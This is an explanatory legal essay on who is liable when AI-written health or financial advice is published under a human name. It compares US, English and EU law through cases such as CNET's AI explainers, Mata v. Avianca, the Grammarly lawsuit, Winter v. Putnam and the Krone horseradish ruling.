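# Who Is Responsible When AI-Generated Advice Is Published Under a Human Name

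## How AI-written advice comes to carry a person's name

People ask chatbots to write advice about money, health and how to live, and some of that advice is published under a human name. Readers sometimes act on it and are harmed. Three parties might then have to pay damages: the company that built the AI model, the company that offered it to users, and the person or firm that published the advice. Courts in the United States, England and the European Union have decided very few cases like this, so lawyers mostly argue from older law about books, newspapers, defective goods and professional advice.

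The rules also vary by place. Each US state has its own tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and some federal statutes also apply. English judges developed most of England's tort law case by case. EU countries have their own rules on carelessness but share an EU law on defective products.

### Who handles the text, and what each can check

The *developer* trains and supplies the model. The *deployer* offers a model to users through its own app, site or service. The *republisher* publishes AI-written text under a human name, and the *reader* relies on that text and comes to harm.

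One company can fill more than one of these roles. OpenAI trains its own models and runs ChatGPT, so it is both developer and deployer. Grammarly, the writing assistant, built a feature on other companies' language models, according to a post by its chief executive quoted in Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). In that case, the developer and the deployer were different firms. CNET, a technology news site, wrote articles with what its editor called an "internally designed AI engine" and published them itself, so it was both deployer and republisher.

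The developer controls how the model behaves in general, including what it learns from, which questions it declines and how readily it adds a warning. Before release, the developer can test the model on thousands of dosing questions and measure how often the answers are wrong. But it can't check the particular answer a writer copies, and it normally never finds out that the answer was published in a newsletter.

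The deployer is a little closer to the published advice. It writes the standing instructions for the model in its product, decides which warnings appear beside the answers, and can block whole topics. It often has a log of the conversation too, but the log ends when the user copies the text and leaves.

The republisher has the finished text and, usually, plenty of time to check it. She can look up a dose, ask a pharmacist, keep or cut a warning, and choose whose name goes on the text. Often she is the only person who knows both that an AI wrote it and that the public is about to read it.

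Readers see only the text and the name. They can be sceptical or ask a doctor, but they can't take an AI's involvement into account if nobody told them about it. For example, The Decoder's *Amazon is still struggling to stem the flood of AI-generated fake books* (2025) explains that authors who use Amazon's self-publishing service must tell the company if AI was involved. Amazon does not pass this information on to buyers.

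### How the name gets there

The simplest route is for a writer to paste an AI's answer into her own article and sign it. This may well be the most common route, and it is the hardest to document, because the published page looks just like one she wrote herself. In the nearest reported case, Indicator and the German broadcaster NDR traced a network of health accounts with millions of followers, and more than half a dozen books, to "Dr. Kim Bado", a "Surgeon & Health expert". The accounts' videos were AI-generated, including one that recommends broccoli against cancer. Bado is the pseudonym of a real doctor who heads an obstetrics and gynaecology department at a German hospital. The case is an imperfect example of a writer signing a chatbot's text, since the name was not quite his own and the AI link is clearest for the videos. His medical credentials were genuine, though, and they helped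 to sell the books.

Publishers can also use a byline that names no particular person. The best-known example was CNET, which from November 2022 used its AI engine to help write 77 explainers on personal finance under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Fortune (2023) noted that readers had to click on the byline to learn that technology had played a part in the writing. One article, on compound interest, gave a year's earnings on $10,000 at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. According to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*, the editor-in-chief said that editors had outlined the stories, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts before publication. CNET audited all 77 after an outside publication found errors, and Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reported corrections on 41 of them.

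The CNET case is more than an embarrassing anecdote because humans were involved. Each article also carried an editor's name, as Gizmodo pointed out, and the company said its staff had reviewed and fact-checked the work. Gizmodo's explanation for the missed errors is that an editor reading a simple explainer normally assumes the writer tried to get it right, and can't assume that of a machine. This seems plausible, but a minute with a calculator would have caught the mistake in the compound-interest article.

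*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That is plausible, but a minute with a calculator would have caught the compound-interest mistake."*

Other publishers invent the author. Fortune reported that Sports Illustrated ran articles under the names of writers who did not exist. On Amazon, the practice is now routine in some categories. For *82% of Amazon "Herbal Remedies" Books in 2025 Were Likely AI-Written*, Originality.ai (2025) scanned 558 paperbacks published between January and September 2025 and flagged 82% as likely AI-written. The category's bestseller for much of that summer was *The Natural Healing Handbook* by "Luna Filby", an author the firm could find no trace of outside the book. One buyer who wanted its recipe for blood sugar balance complained that the instructions used different ingredients from the ones listed.

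Originality.ai sells the detector it used, and it scanned previews, descriptions and author biographies rather than whole books, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. PPC Land (2026) reported that Originality.ai's later count was similar, at 77% of 844 self-help books in Amazon's "Success" category.

AI-written health books can put readers in physical danger. In 2023, 404 Media found mushroom-foraging guides on Amazon that appeared to be written by ChatGPT, two of them credited to an "Edwin J. Smith" with no other trace online. It quoted a warning that a poor description can lead someone to eat a poisonous species. The OECD's *AI-Generated Books Spread Misinformation on Amazon After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also mentions mushroom guides. It lists injury and death among its harm types, but treats the spread of conspiracy theories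 as the harm that has already happened. The OECD labels this classification as AI-generated. Social media accounts can give an invented author a face as well as a name, and Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) found accounts with AI-generated doctors still thriving this year.

Nobody can sue Luna Filby. Somebody uploaded the book and collects the money, however, and that person or firm is the republisher.

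Professionals attach their names differently, by signing drafts as part of their job. Doctors do this when they send patients AI-drafted messages, and lawyers do it when they file court documents. *An overview of GenAI issues in the courtroom* describes a federal judge in New York sanctioning a law firm that had used ChatGPT in its filings and cited court opinions that did not exist. US federal procedure requires whoever signs a filing to make sure its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, and the judge held the lawyers to that regardless of where the false text came from. But lawyers owe this duty to the court, so it doesn't follow that someone who signs a health column owes the same duty to everyone who reads it.

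Finally, a company can attach a real expert's name to AI-written advice without the expert's knowledge. The Decoder reported that the cardiologist Eric Topol has complained of dozens of cookbooks and health guides on Amazon under his name, and that at least one buyer bought a book because his name was on it. The case that has reached a court involves Grammarly.

Grammarly launched "Expert Review" for paying customers in August 2025. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, describes how it worked in her *Class Action Complaint* (2026). When a user uploaded a draft, the tool displayed a message that it was finding experts, followed by "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and a summary of her career. Short comments appeared under her name beside passages of the draft. Clicking on one opened a longer suggestion, "inspired by" her, and a button that inserted sample text. In her newsletter, Angwin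 describes one sample, an invented scene of a patient's medical details going to Facebook, ready to paste into a news article. Grammarly had never asked her for permission. It did tell users, in a disclaimer that Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026) reproduces, that the references to experts did not imply affiliation or endorsement.

Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on March 11, 2026, for herself and hundreds of others. Her claims rest on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their own names, and on unjust enrichment. Superhuman withdrew the feature the same day. Its chief executive apologised, said the decision to withdraw it came before the lawsuit, and called the legal claims "without merit". According to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the case is before Judge John G. Koeltl in New York. As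 of June 2026, Law360 listed the filing but no ruling.

The law professor Jennifer Rothman (2026), in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, thinks Angwin has a strong case and could add more claims, such as false endorsement under federal trademark law. All these claims protect the person whose name the company used or restrict misuse of that name, and none is a claim by a user harmed by following the advice. Angwin mentions such a user only once, when she worries that someone who gets a bad grade after taking "her" advice will blame her.

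### An invented case

Suppose a wellness writer asks a chatbot how much of a supplement an adult should take each day. The chatbot gives a dose that is far too high, followed by a warning to check with a doctor first. She deletes the warning and publishes the rest under her own name. A reader takes that dose and needs hospital treatment that costs $100,000. The writer, the reader, the company that runs the chatbot and the company that licenses the model to it are all separate parties.

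This case is made up, but nothing in it is unusual. The error began with the model, the writer removed the warning that was the only safeguard, and the reader never saw the chatbot.

### What the reader would have to prove

The reader's most obvious claim is *negligence*, liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that was owed. The reader must prove that each of its four parts is more likely true than not.

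- **Duty.** The defendant must have owed this reader a legal obligation to take reasonable care, known as a duty of care. Drivers owe one to other people on the road. Whether a writer owes one to thousands of strangers is much less clear, and many claims against authors fail here.
- **Breach.** The defendant must have been less careful than a reasonable person in the same position. Cutting a safety warning from a dose she never checked looks bad for the writer. For the developer the question is harder, because every model makes some mistakes and a court would have to decide how many, and of what kind, a careful company would have prevented.
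- **Causation.** The harm must not have happened anyway, and the link must be close enough for the law to count. The reader might have ignored the warning had it been there, in which case deleting it changed nothing, though publishing the dose still did. The developer and the deployer will say that the writer's edit broke the link to them.
- **Damage.** Someone must have suffered actual harm. If nobody takes the dose, nobody has a negligence claim, however careless the article.

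*Strict liability* removes the need to prove carelessness. If the supplement had contained a poison, the reader could hold its manufacturer liable by showing that the product was defective and caused the injury, even if the factory had taken every precaution. (In the United States, claims about a product's design or warnings often still involve a test of reasonableness.) In the invented case, the pills match their label and the defect is in the words, which courts have long been reluctant to treat as a product.

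The kind of loss also matters. The $100,000 comes from an injury to the reader's body, and the law treats medical bills and lost wages of that sort as part of the injury. A saver who relied on CNET's $10,300 figure would lose money without being injured, which lawyers call pure economic loss. American and English courts generally refuse to compensate this in negligence unless the parties had a special relationship or the defendant took on responsibility for the advice. Part of the reason is that one wrong figure can mislead a million savers at once, and the publisher could face claims out of all proportion to its mistake.

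European countries differ on liability for purely financial loss. German law protects a list of interests such as life, health and property, and leaves purely financial loss mostly to contract and special rules. French law draws no such line in principle, so a misled saver starts from a better legal position in France than in Germany.

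## When the person named becomes legally the author

Under defamation law, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation, anyone who repeats a statement is as liable as if she had made it first, even if she names her source. In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1963), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest British court, Lord Devlin explained that hearsay counts the same as a direct statement in defamation, so a newspaper cannot escape liability by presenting an accusation as a rumour. American courts apply the same general rule. Both countries make exceptions, such as for fair reports of court proceedings.

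A false accusation does new damage each time it reaches a new audience, whoever thought of it first. If writers could escape liability by pointing to a source, they could easily spread any accusation they liked. If a newspaper can't escape liability by openly crediting an informant, a writer who credits a chatbot only after being sued is hardly in a better position.

This rule protects the person written about, so it doesn't give a claim to a reader who followed bad advice, but it does settle whose statement it is. In the United States, the person suing must also show that the republisher was at fault. If that person is a private individual, this usually means showing carelessness. American newspapers have long had a defence when they reprint a reputable news agency's story with no reason to doubt it. A writer who copies a chatbot might claim the same defence. The comparison is weak because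 the defence rests on the agency's record of checking facts, while AI companies warn their users that answers may be wrong.

In the best-known American case on AI and defamation, the false allegation was never republished. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, recounts how ChatGPT invented an embezzlement allegation against the radio host Mark Walters while the journalist Frederick Riehl was researching a lawsuit. Riehl had seen several warnings about errors and worked out that the allegation was false. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. If Riehl had published the allegation, his readers would have seen his byline but not the warnings. Tedone expects the harder cases to involve this kind of republication, and considers it still an open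 question in England who publishes an AI's words.

### How adoption works

Outside defamation, lawyers more often speak of *adoption*, which means treating a text as one's own statement by signing it, endorsing it or presenting it as one's own. Under the US federal rules of evidence, a lawyer can use a statement against an opposing party who showed that she accepted it as true, even if someone else made it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has warned companies since 2008 that they may be held responsible for an outsider's article on their website if they explicitly or implicitly endorse it.

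While the chatbot's answer about the supplement dose is still in the wellness writer's chat window, she has told nobody anything. She then selects it for an article and cuts the warning, leaving a text that the chatbot never produced in that form. She publishes it under her name without mentioning AI, so readers see her as the only speaker and have no reason to discount her word. These are all her own acts, and none of them depends on who composed the sentences.

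A byline probably matters most in a claim about misleading advice, because it invites readers to trust the text. A defamation claim can rest on the act of publishing, even if the text is anonymous.

Ghostwriting is the nearest everyday comparison. A celebrity who signs a ghostwritten diet book has made its claims, and few people would accept "my ghostwriter got it wrong" as a complete answer. But an injured reader could try to sue a ghostwriter and not an AI model, which is not a person, so the person whose name is on AI-generated text becomes a more obvious target.

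When the person named adopts a statement, it becomes hers, but that does not settle whether she owed the reader any care or was careless in making it.

### What a signature commits a lawyer to

Courts have worked out the consequences of signing AI text most fully for court filings. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to anyone who presents a paper to a US federal trial court, whether or not she is a lawyer. By signing the paper, filing it or later arguing for it, she certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing the law. She certifies this only to the best of her knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so she vouches for having looked into it without guaranteeing that every line is right.

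In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case, a lawyer signed a document citing court opinions that he had not checked and that turned out to be invented. Castel (2023), the judge, found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca had read it for style ("I was basically looking for a flow") but had looked up none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he wrote that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them.

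Judge Castel based the sanctions in *Mata* on bad faith, much of it after the filing, though people sometimes cite the case for more than that. The lawyers stood by the fake opinions when the airline and the court questioned them, and LoDuca falsely told the court he was on vacation. Castel wrote that if they had admitted the problem early, the record "would look quite different".

Later decisions come closer to punishing lawyers simply for signing what they had not read. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a legal-AI vendor's list that links to the court orders, includes a 2025 Wyoming case in which the lawyer who used the AI had to pay $3,000 and two colleagues who signed without reviewing the text had to pay $1,000 each. In June 2026 a federal court in Mississippi went further, removing two local lawyers from a case and fining them $1,000 each over filings they had not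 reviewed, which other lawyers had drafted.

A Delaware judge was more lenient, finding that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but fining only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. Judges evidently adjust the penalty to the blame, but a signer can still be found to have broken the rules even if he had little part in the drafting.

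It also doesn't seem to matter much which tool produced the mistake, or whether a tool was used at all. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit admonished a lawyer for citing three nonexistent cases. The court did not decide whether the lawyer had used AI, because the citations broke the rule either way. The following month the Sixth Circuit refused to pay a court-appointed lawyer for an appeal in which a specialist legal research tool had supplied three invented quotations. He had left staff to supervise the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that put the hallucination rates of specialist tools at 17% to 33%.

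The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about AI-invented material. By October 10, 2026 it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States. Vaquill counted 14 US decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Not all of these decisions ended in a penalty. The growth also reflects more people using AI and more judges looking for its mistakes, so it is weak evidence that individual lawyers have become more careless.

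About 885 of the US entries involve people representing themselves, compared with 587 that involve lawyers. The duty to check therefore isn't confined to professionals, which is useful for the comparison with republishers. Many of the lawyers also work with little backup. In a sample of 114 cases, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that half of the law firms were solo practices and another 40% had 25 lawyers or fewer. Courts have not treated a small office as an excuse. A wellness writer without an editor also has little backup.

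The comparison does not hold for compensation. The largest US award on the tracker, $110,204.38 in Oregon, consisted of $94,704.38 for the other side's legal fees and a penalty paid to the court. None of it would go to someone who had relied on the text.

### Blaming the machine

California Civil Code section 1714.46, better known by its bill number, AB 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from pleading in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts dates the change to January 1, 2026 and calls it "narrow but targeted".

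The statute is narrow. Defendants can still argue about causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm. They can also produce evidence that someone else was at fault, according to a machine-generated summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. The wellness writer "used" AI, so the statute covers her and she can't argue that the chatbot did it. She can still argue that the reader would have taken the same dose anyway, or that the chatbot's makers were careless and should bear part of the loss.

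The statute removes a defence but does not create a claim, so the reader still has to prove the usual elements of negligence. It probably matters less to the person named on the article than to a company whose AI agent sends messages that no employee reads, because she edited and posted the article herself, and "autonomously" was never a good description of that.

English law seems to reach a similar result without any statute. The main evidence is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group with government backing that explains how English law applies to new technology. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker says leading technology barristers produced the statement with an expert group that included him. A consultation on the draft took place in January and February, according to 5RB's *Liability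 for AI harms legal statement published*.

The Statement is not binding law. But courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker notes, and there are few English judgments on AI liability to rely on instead. It's best to read the Statement as a careful prediction by well-qualified lawyers.

The drafters start from the premise that an AI has no legal personality, so it can't owe anyone a duty or be sued. It follows that nobody can be *vicariously* liable for it, in the way an employer is liable for a careless employee. The writer can't shift the blame to the chatbot, but the reader can't hold her automatically liable for its mistakes either. The reader has to identify something careless that a person did, such as publishing a dose without looking it up.

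### Who made the statement, under English law

For careless false statements, known as *negligent misstatement*, the drafters look for a legal person who made the statement, had it made on their behalf, or adopted it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has decided whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf, and that whether someone has adopted a statement is a question of fact. A company that presents a chatbot as speaking for it will probably be held responsible for what the chatbot produces. Someone who states or implies that the output is correct may also be held responsible.

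By contrast, Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that a person who openly passes on a text as AI output, and has no view of her own about it, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy. This is the most helpful part of the Statement for byline cases because it shows what difference the human name makes. Suppose the wellness writer had posted a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, with the warning intact and a note that she had no idea whether it was right. She would have a respectable argument that she had not adopted the answer, but she lost that argument by publishing it under her own name without mentioning AI.

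The drafters use a different test for defamation, and they changed it during the consultation. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the draft had separated "primary" publishers, who create the material, from "secondary" ones, who pass it on and have more protection. That left it unclear who creates what an AI writes. The final version asks instead whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. This is more likely if she manually reviewed the output before publication or deliberately deployed the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

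The law firms that summarised the Statement describe the effect of manual review differently. Mishcon de Reya says it makes a party more likely to count as a publisher, under a test that is "highly fact-specific". Enyo Law reports that anyone who manually reviews the output before publication "will be liable as an editor". Mishcon de Reya's reading fits better with a test that depends on the facts, and it would be odd if a proofreader who only corrected punctuation automatically became liable for libel.

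For most republishers the difference hardly matters. The wellness writer chose the text, changed it and posted it, which counts as participation on any reading. CNET would satisfy both parts of the test, since its editors worked on the AI's drafts and the company published them as its business. Slaughter and May treats "robo-journalism" as the straightforward case. The question is harder for companies further from the reader. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) says the drafters think even a company that only licensed out its model might count as a publisher, if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication.

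### Does the test discourage checking?

If reading a text before publication helps make someone its publisher, the safest course might be not to read it. A version of this problem arose in American law in 1995, when a New York court treated an online service as a publisher partly because it moderated its users' posts. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, which protects websites that host other people's content.

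The incentive to skip human review is weaker than it looks for anyone who publishes advice as a business. Deliberately using AI to publish to the public also points towards liability, so a company that switches off review remains exposed. It may also lose several common defamation defences, which Whittaker reports will not be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. In England, for example, the defence of honest opinion fails if the defendant did not hold the opinion, and if nobody read the text, it is hard to identify anyone who held it.

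Publishing unchecked text can also be negligent in itself. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists failure to oversee an AI's output among the things the drafters consider likely to be negligent. They were discussing professionals who use AI in their work, so whether this applies to a wellness writer depends on whether she owes her readers a duty of care. If she does, printing a dose she never looked up would clearly breach it.

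A&O Shearman answers a similar objection about software. The drafters suggest that a developer may take on a duty of care by issuing safety updates, which seems to reward doing nothing. The firm replies that withholding updates makes an injury more likely and makes the developer look worse if a court finds a duty anyway. The same reasoning applies to checking text, and a check may also find the error in time to prevent the injury and the lawsuit.

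Some incentive to skip review remains. In the drafters' view, an operator who labels output as AI-generated and makes clear that nobody has reviewed it is less likely to count as having made or adopted the statement. Someone running a large automated advice site could reasonably prefer labelling to hiring checkers. Readers would at least know that the advice was unreviewed AI output, but a wrong dose would be just as dangerous to anyone who took it.

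### Human review in place of a label

Two statutes require a label on certain AI text but waive the requirement if a human has reviewed the text.

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control *and* a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The duty applies to "deployers", meaning anyone who uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. That definition would probably include a wellness writer who earns money from her articles, but Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* describes the boundary as unclear for individual creators who use someone else's tool.

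The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on July 27, left that date in place. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the regulation delayed a separate duty, which requires companies that supply AI systems to mark output in machine-readable form. For systems already on the market, that delay ended on December 2. The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on July 20, and Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* warns that an exception that seems to apply under the article's text may be narrower under the guidelines.

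To use the exemption and leave off the label, a publisher needs someone who holds editorial responsibility for the text. If a reader later sues, the publisher will struggle to argue that the words were attributable only to the machine. This is an argument by analogy, because the Act leaves compensation to other law and mostly relies on regulators to enforce its duties. Still, the fact that someone held editorial responsibility would help a court decide whose statement it was.

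However, the exemption depends on a process that can miss errors. Many of CNET's explainers needed corrections even though editors had worked on them. If the rule had applied to them, CNET would have had a good case for leaving off the label. The wellness writer might too, because she read the answer closely enough to find the warning and delete it.

Since January 1, 2025, California's AB 3030 has applied to health facilities, clinics, doctors' offices and group practices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, as BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* explains. These messages must carry a notice that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a human. The law does not cover appointment reminders or bills. The notice is unnecessary if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message (California Legislature, *California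 AB 3030*, 2024). The Medical Board of California (2024) recorded this exemption as a late amendment to the bill.

The board can discipline doctors who break the rule, and Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) describes separate enforcement against licensed clinics and facilities. Unlike Article 50(4), the exemption requires a reviewer qualified to spot a wrong dose. But it does not ensure that a busy doctor reads the twentieth draft of the evening as carefully as the first.

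A patient may never learn that an AI drafted the message her doctor reviewed, just as a reader may never learn that an AI drafted a signed article. But the patient has less need to argue that the doctor adopted the AI's words, because doctors already owe their patients a duty of care. The wellness writer has no such relationship with her readers.

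## When an author or publisher owes readers correct advice

Someone injured by following a stranger's article has to persuade a court that the writer or publisher owed a duty of care to people like them. American courts have mostly refused to recognize such a duty for published work. English and EU law reach similar results on different legal grounds, but are less settled. None of the leading cases involved AI.

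### The mushroom guide

The leading American case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under California law. In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts went picking and used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, alleging that the book gave misleading information about identifying the deadliest species. Putnam had not written or edited the book. Two British authors wrote it for a British publisher, and Putnam bought finished copies to sell in the United States.

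The readers argued that the book was a defective product, which would have made Putnam strictly liable. Judge Joseph Sneed disagreed, using a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets as an example. Its paper and print may be a product, he wrote, but the ideas and their expression are not. Strict liability developed for things like tyres, cars and insecticides, on the theory that their sellers are best placed to bear the cost of accidents. Sneed thought applying the same rule to words would frighten people out of writing. He cited a New York judge who, in a case about a student hurt doing a textbook science project, had asked whether any author would risk writing about how to cut trees or keep bees.

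The readers then proposed limiting strict liability to books that teach a physical activity and that people use while doing something dangerous. The judges thought this limit could not be maintained because ideas often come with proposed actions, and they refused to treat "How To Exercise Properly" books differently from "How To Live A Good Life" books. This is one of the weaker parts of the opinion, since it isn't hard to tell a guide to poisonous mushrooms from a book on the good life, and courts regularly draw finer distinctions.

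The readers had a better argument in comparing the mushroom guide to aeronautical charts, which also depict natural features for people doing something hazardous. Several courts, including the Ninth Circuit itself in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), had held that the charts pilots use to land are products. In that case a plane crashed on its way into Las Vegas, and the chart showed the approach in two drawings that seemed to share a scale but didn't. In a later California case the chart left out the highest land near the landing site. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide is like a book on how to use a compass. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

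The remark about software was made in passing and isn't binding, but lawyers suing AI companies can obviously use it. It is less useful to someone who read an AI-written article, because that reader never used the software. A dose calculator on the wellness writer's website would be much more like a chart than her article is.

On the remaining claim, negligence, the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of the books it publishes, and it found no court that had imposed one. It listed failed claims by a nursing student who tried a textbook's constipation remedy, people caught in an explosion while mixing a chemical from a metalsmithing book, and investors who relied on inaccurate financial publications. It also listed a case over the death of Patricia Smith, who died in 1977 while following a liquid protein diet from *The Last Chance Diet*. In that case,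 a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld the ruling for the publisher in an opinion by Judge Tamilia.

The mushroom pickers also argued that Putnam should have warned readers that the book was incomplete or that it had not checked the contents. The judges replied that a publisher can't know which warnings a book needs without checking the facts, which it has no duty to do. They considered a notice that nobody had checked unnecessary because publishers don't guarantee accuracy anyway. The wellness writer is in a worse position than Putnam. She didn't need to check any facts to know that the dose needed a warning, because the chatbot had supplied one and she cut it.

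*Winter* does not settle what an author owes. The legal website Justia's summary of the case suggests that authors may be liable where publishers are not, but the court was not asked to decide whether the two British authors were liable. Part of the opinion would help an author, because the court declined to extend negligence to "the ideas and expression contained in a book". But its reasoning about a duty to investigate makes most sense for a firm handling someone else's text. A person who publishes a chatbot's answer on her own website is in both the author's and the publisher's position. She can argue that she only passed on text she didn't write, but her byline presents her as its author.

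### Hours for minutes

On December 31, 2016, a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper Kronen-Zeitung published a remedy for rheumatic pain. *What's the worst that could happen?* (2021), a post on a blog about European consumer law, names the columnist as Herbalist Priest Benedikt. He advised readers to spread grated horseradish on the sore area and leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, until the pain of a toxic skin reaction made her take it off.

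She sued the newspaper's publisher and lost twice. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a newspaper containing bad advice was a "defective product" under the 1985 directive on product liability. The court held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that it was not. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, which depends on features of the product itself, such as how the maker presents it and what people use it for. The judges treated the horseradish advice as a service, which the directive does not cover, and the newspaper as merely its medium. The European Commission had proposed separate rules for services in 1990, but they never became law.

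Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, agrees with the judgment and explains its scope. The newspaper would have been defective if its ink had caused the rash. The same reasoning applies to books and journals, whether or not the publisher had editorial control over the advice.

Under the directive, a "producer" includes anyone who puts their name on a product and so presents themselves as its maker, as the opening of the Court's judgment in *VI v KRONE* (2021) sets out. If advice were a product, signing a chatbot's text might be enough to make the signer strictly liable. But the Court ruled out strict liability for the publisher, the printer and "even the author".

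The Consumer Protection Act brought the same directive's strict liability rules into English law, as Bird & Bird's *Pass the mustard* notes. English courts don't have to follow *Krone*, which was decided after Brexit, but they may take it into account. The EU's new directive, which covers software, matters mainly for claims against AI companies.

The judges left open claims based on fault, which depend on each country's law. Under Austria's civil code, an expert who carelessly gives harmful advice for reward is liable for it, while other advisers are generally liable only for harm they knowingly caused. A lay writer who believed the chatbot therefore faces little risk of liability in Austria, but a pharmacist with a paid column faces more.

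### Advice meant for someone in particular

The English law of negligent misstatement comes from a dispute over a bank reference. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided by the House of Lords in 1963, an advertising agency had placed orders for a client and would have to pay for them itself if the client didn't. The agency asked the client's bank, Heller, through its own bank, whether the client was financially sound. Heller gave a favourable reference but said it was "without responsibility". The client failed and the agency lost £17,000.

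English courts had until then generally refused claims for money lost through careless words, unless the parties had a contract or a relationship of trust, such as solicitor and client. The Lords allowed more of these claims. Fitzgerald's *Liability in Negligence for Statement*, a student note in the Sydney Law Review, collects their different descriptions of the new duty. Lord Morris thought it arose if someone with a special skill undertook to use it for a person who relied on it, or if others could reasonably rely on someone's judgment or "ability to make careful inquiry". Lord Devlin looked for a relationship "equivalent to contract". Lord Pearce thought that a casual, social enquiry would not create a duty.

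The agency still lost because, although *Hedley Byrne* created the duty, the words "without responsibility" stopped it from arising on the facts of the case. Lord Morris, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, explained that someone who accepts a reply on a stated condition can't then "reject the stipulation". In *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court emphasised reliance, finding it hard to see how the agency could reasonably rely on the reference once the bank had disclaimed responsibility. The court in *Hedley Byrne* never decided whether the bank was careless, but *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* argues that it was not.

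Anyone may read a published article, whereas a reference goes to someone who asked for it. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), a case about company accounts, Lord Bridge said the duty of care did not cover statements in "more or less general circulation". He required proof that the adviser knew which person or identifiable group would receive the statement, and for what kind of transaction.

The UK Supreme Court's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018) shows how strictly English courts apply this. A casino wanted to know whether a gambler could cover £1.6 million, and had a sister company ask his bank without mentioning the casino. The bank vouched for him, although he had no account there at the time. His cheques bounced and the casino lost £802,940. The court held that the bank owed the casino no duty, because it had dealt only with the sister company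 and didn't know about the casino. If a reference that careless creates no duty to an undisclosed casino, savers who lose money by following a signed AI article have very little chance of recovering it.

These limits developed in claims for lost money, and English judges are readier to find a duty if a careless statement injures someone. An injured reader would still have to overcome a passage by Lord Denning in a 1951 case about accountants. He thought experts, including makers of marine charts, were not liable to their readers for careless statements in published works, because they wrote to inform people in general and had no particular transaction in mind. Fitzgerald thought *Hedley Byrne* had changed this, and that a chartmaker whose mistake sank a ship would now need a disclaimer or a large insurance policy. No English court seems to have settled the point for an ordinary advice book.

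American courts often start from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law that states can choose to adopt. *Negligent Misrepresentation*, part of a legal guide to Arizona, sets out the section's main rule. The defendant must have supplied false information without reasonable care, either in the course of business or in a transaction in which they had a financial interest. The information must have been supplied to guide others "in their business transaction", and the person suing must have justifiably relied on it and lost money. The claim is also open only to the people, or the limited group, whom the defendant meant to guide or knew the information would reach.

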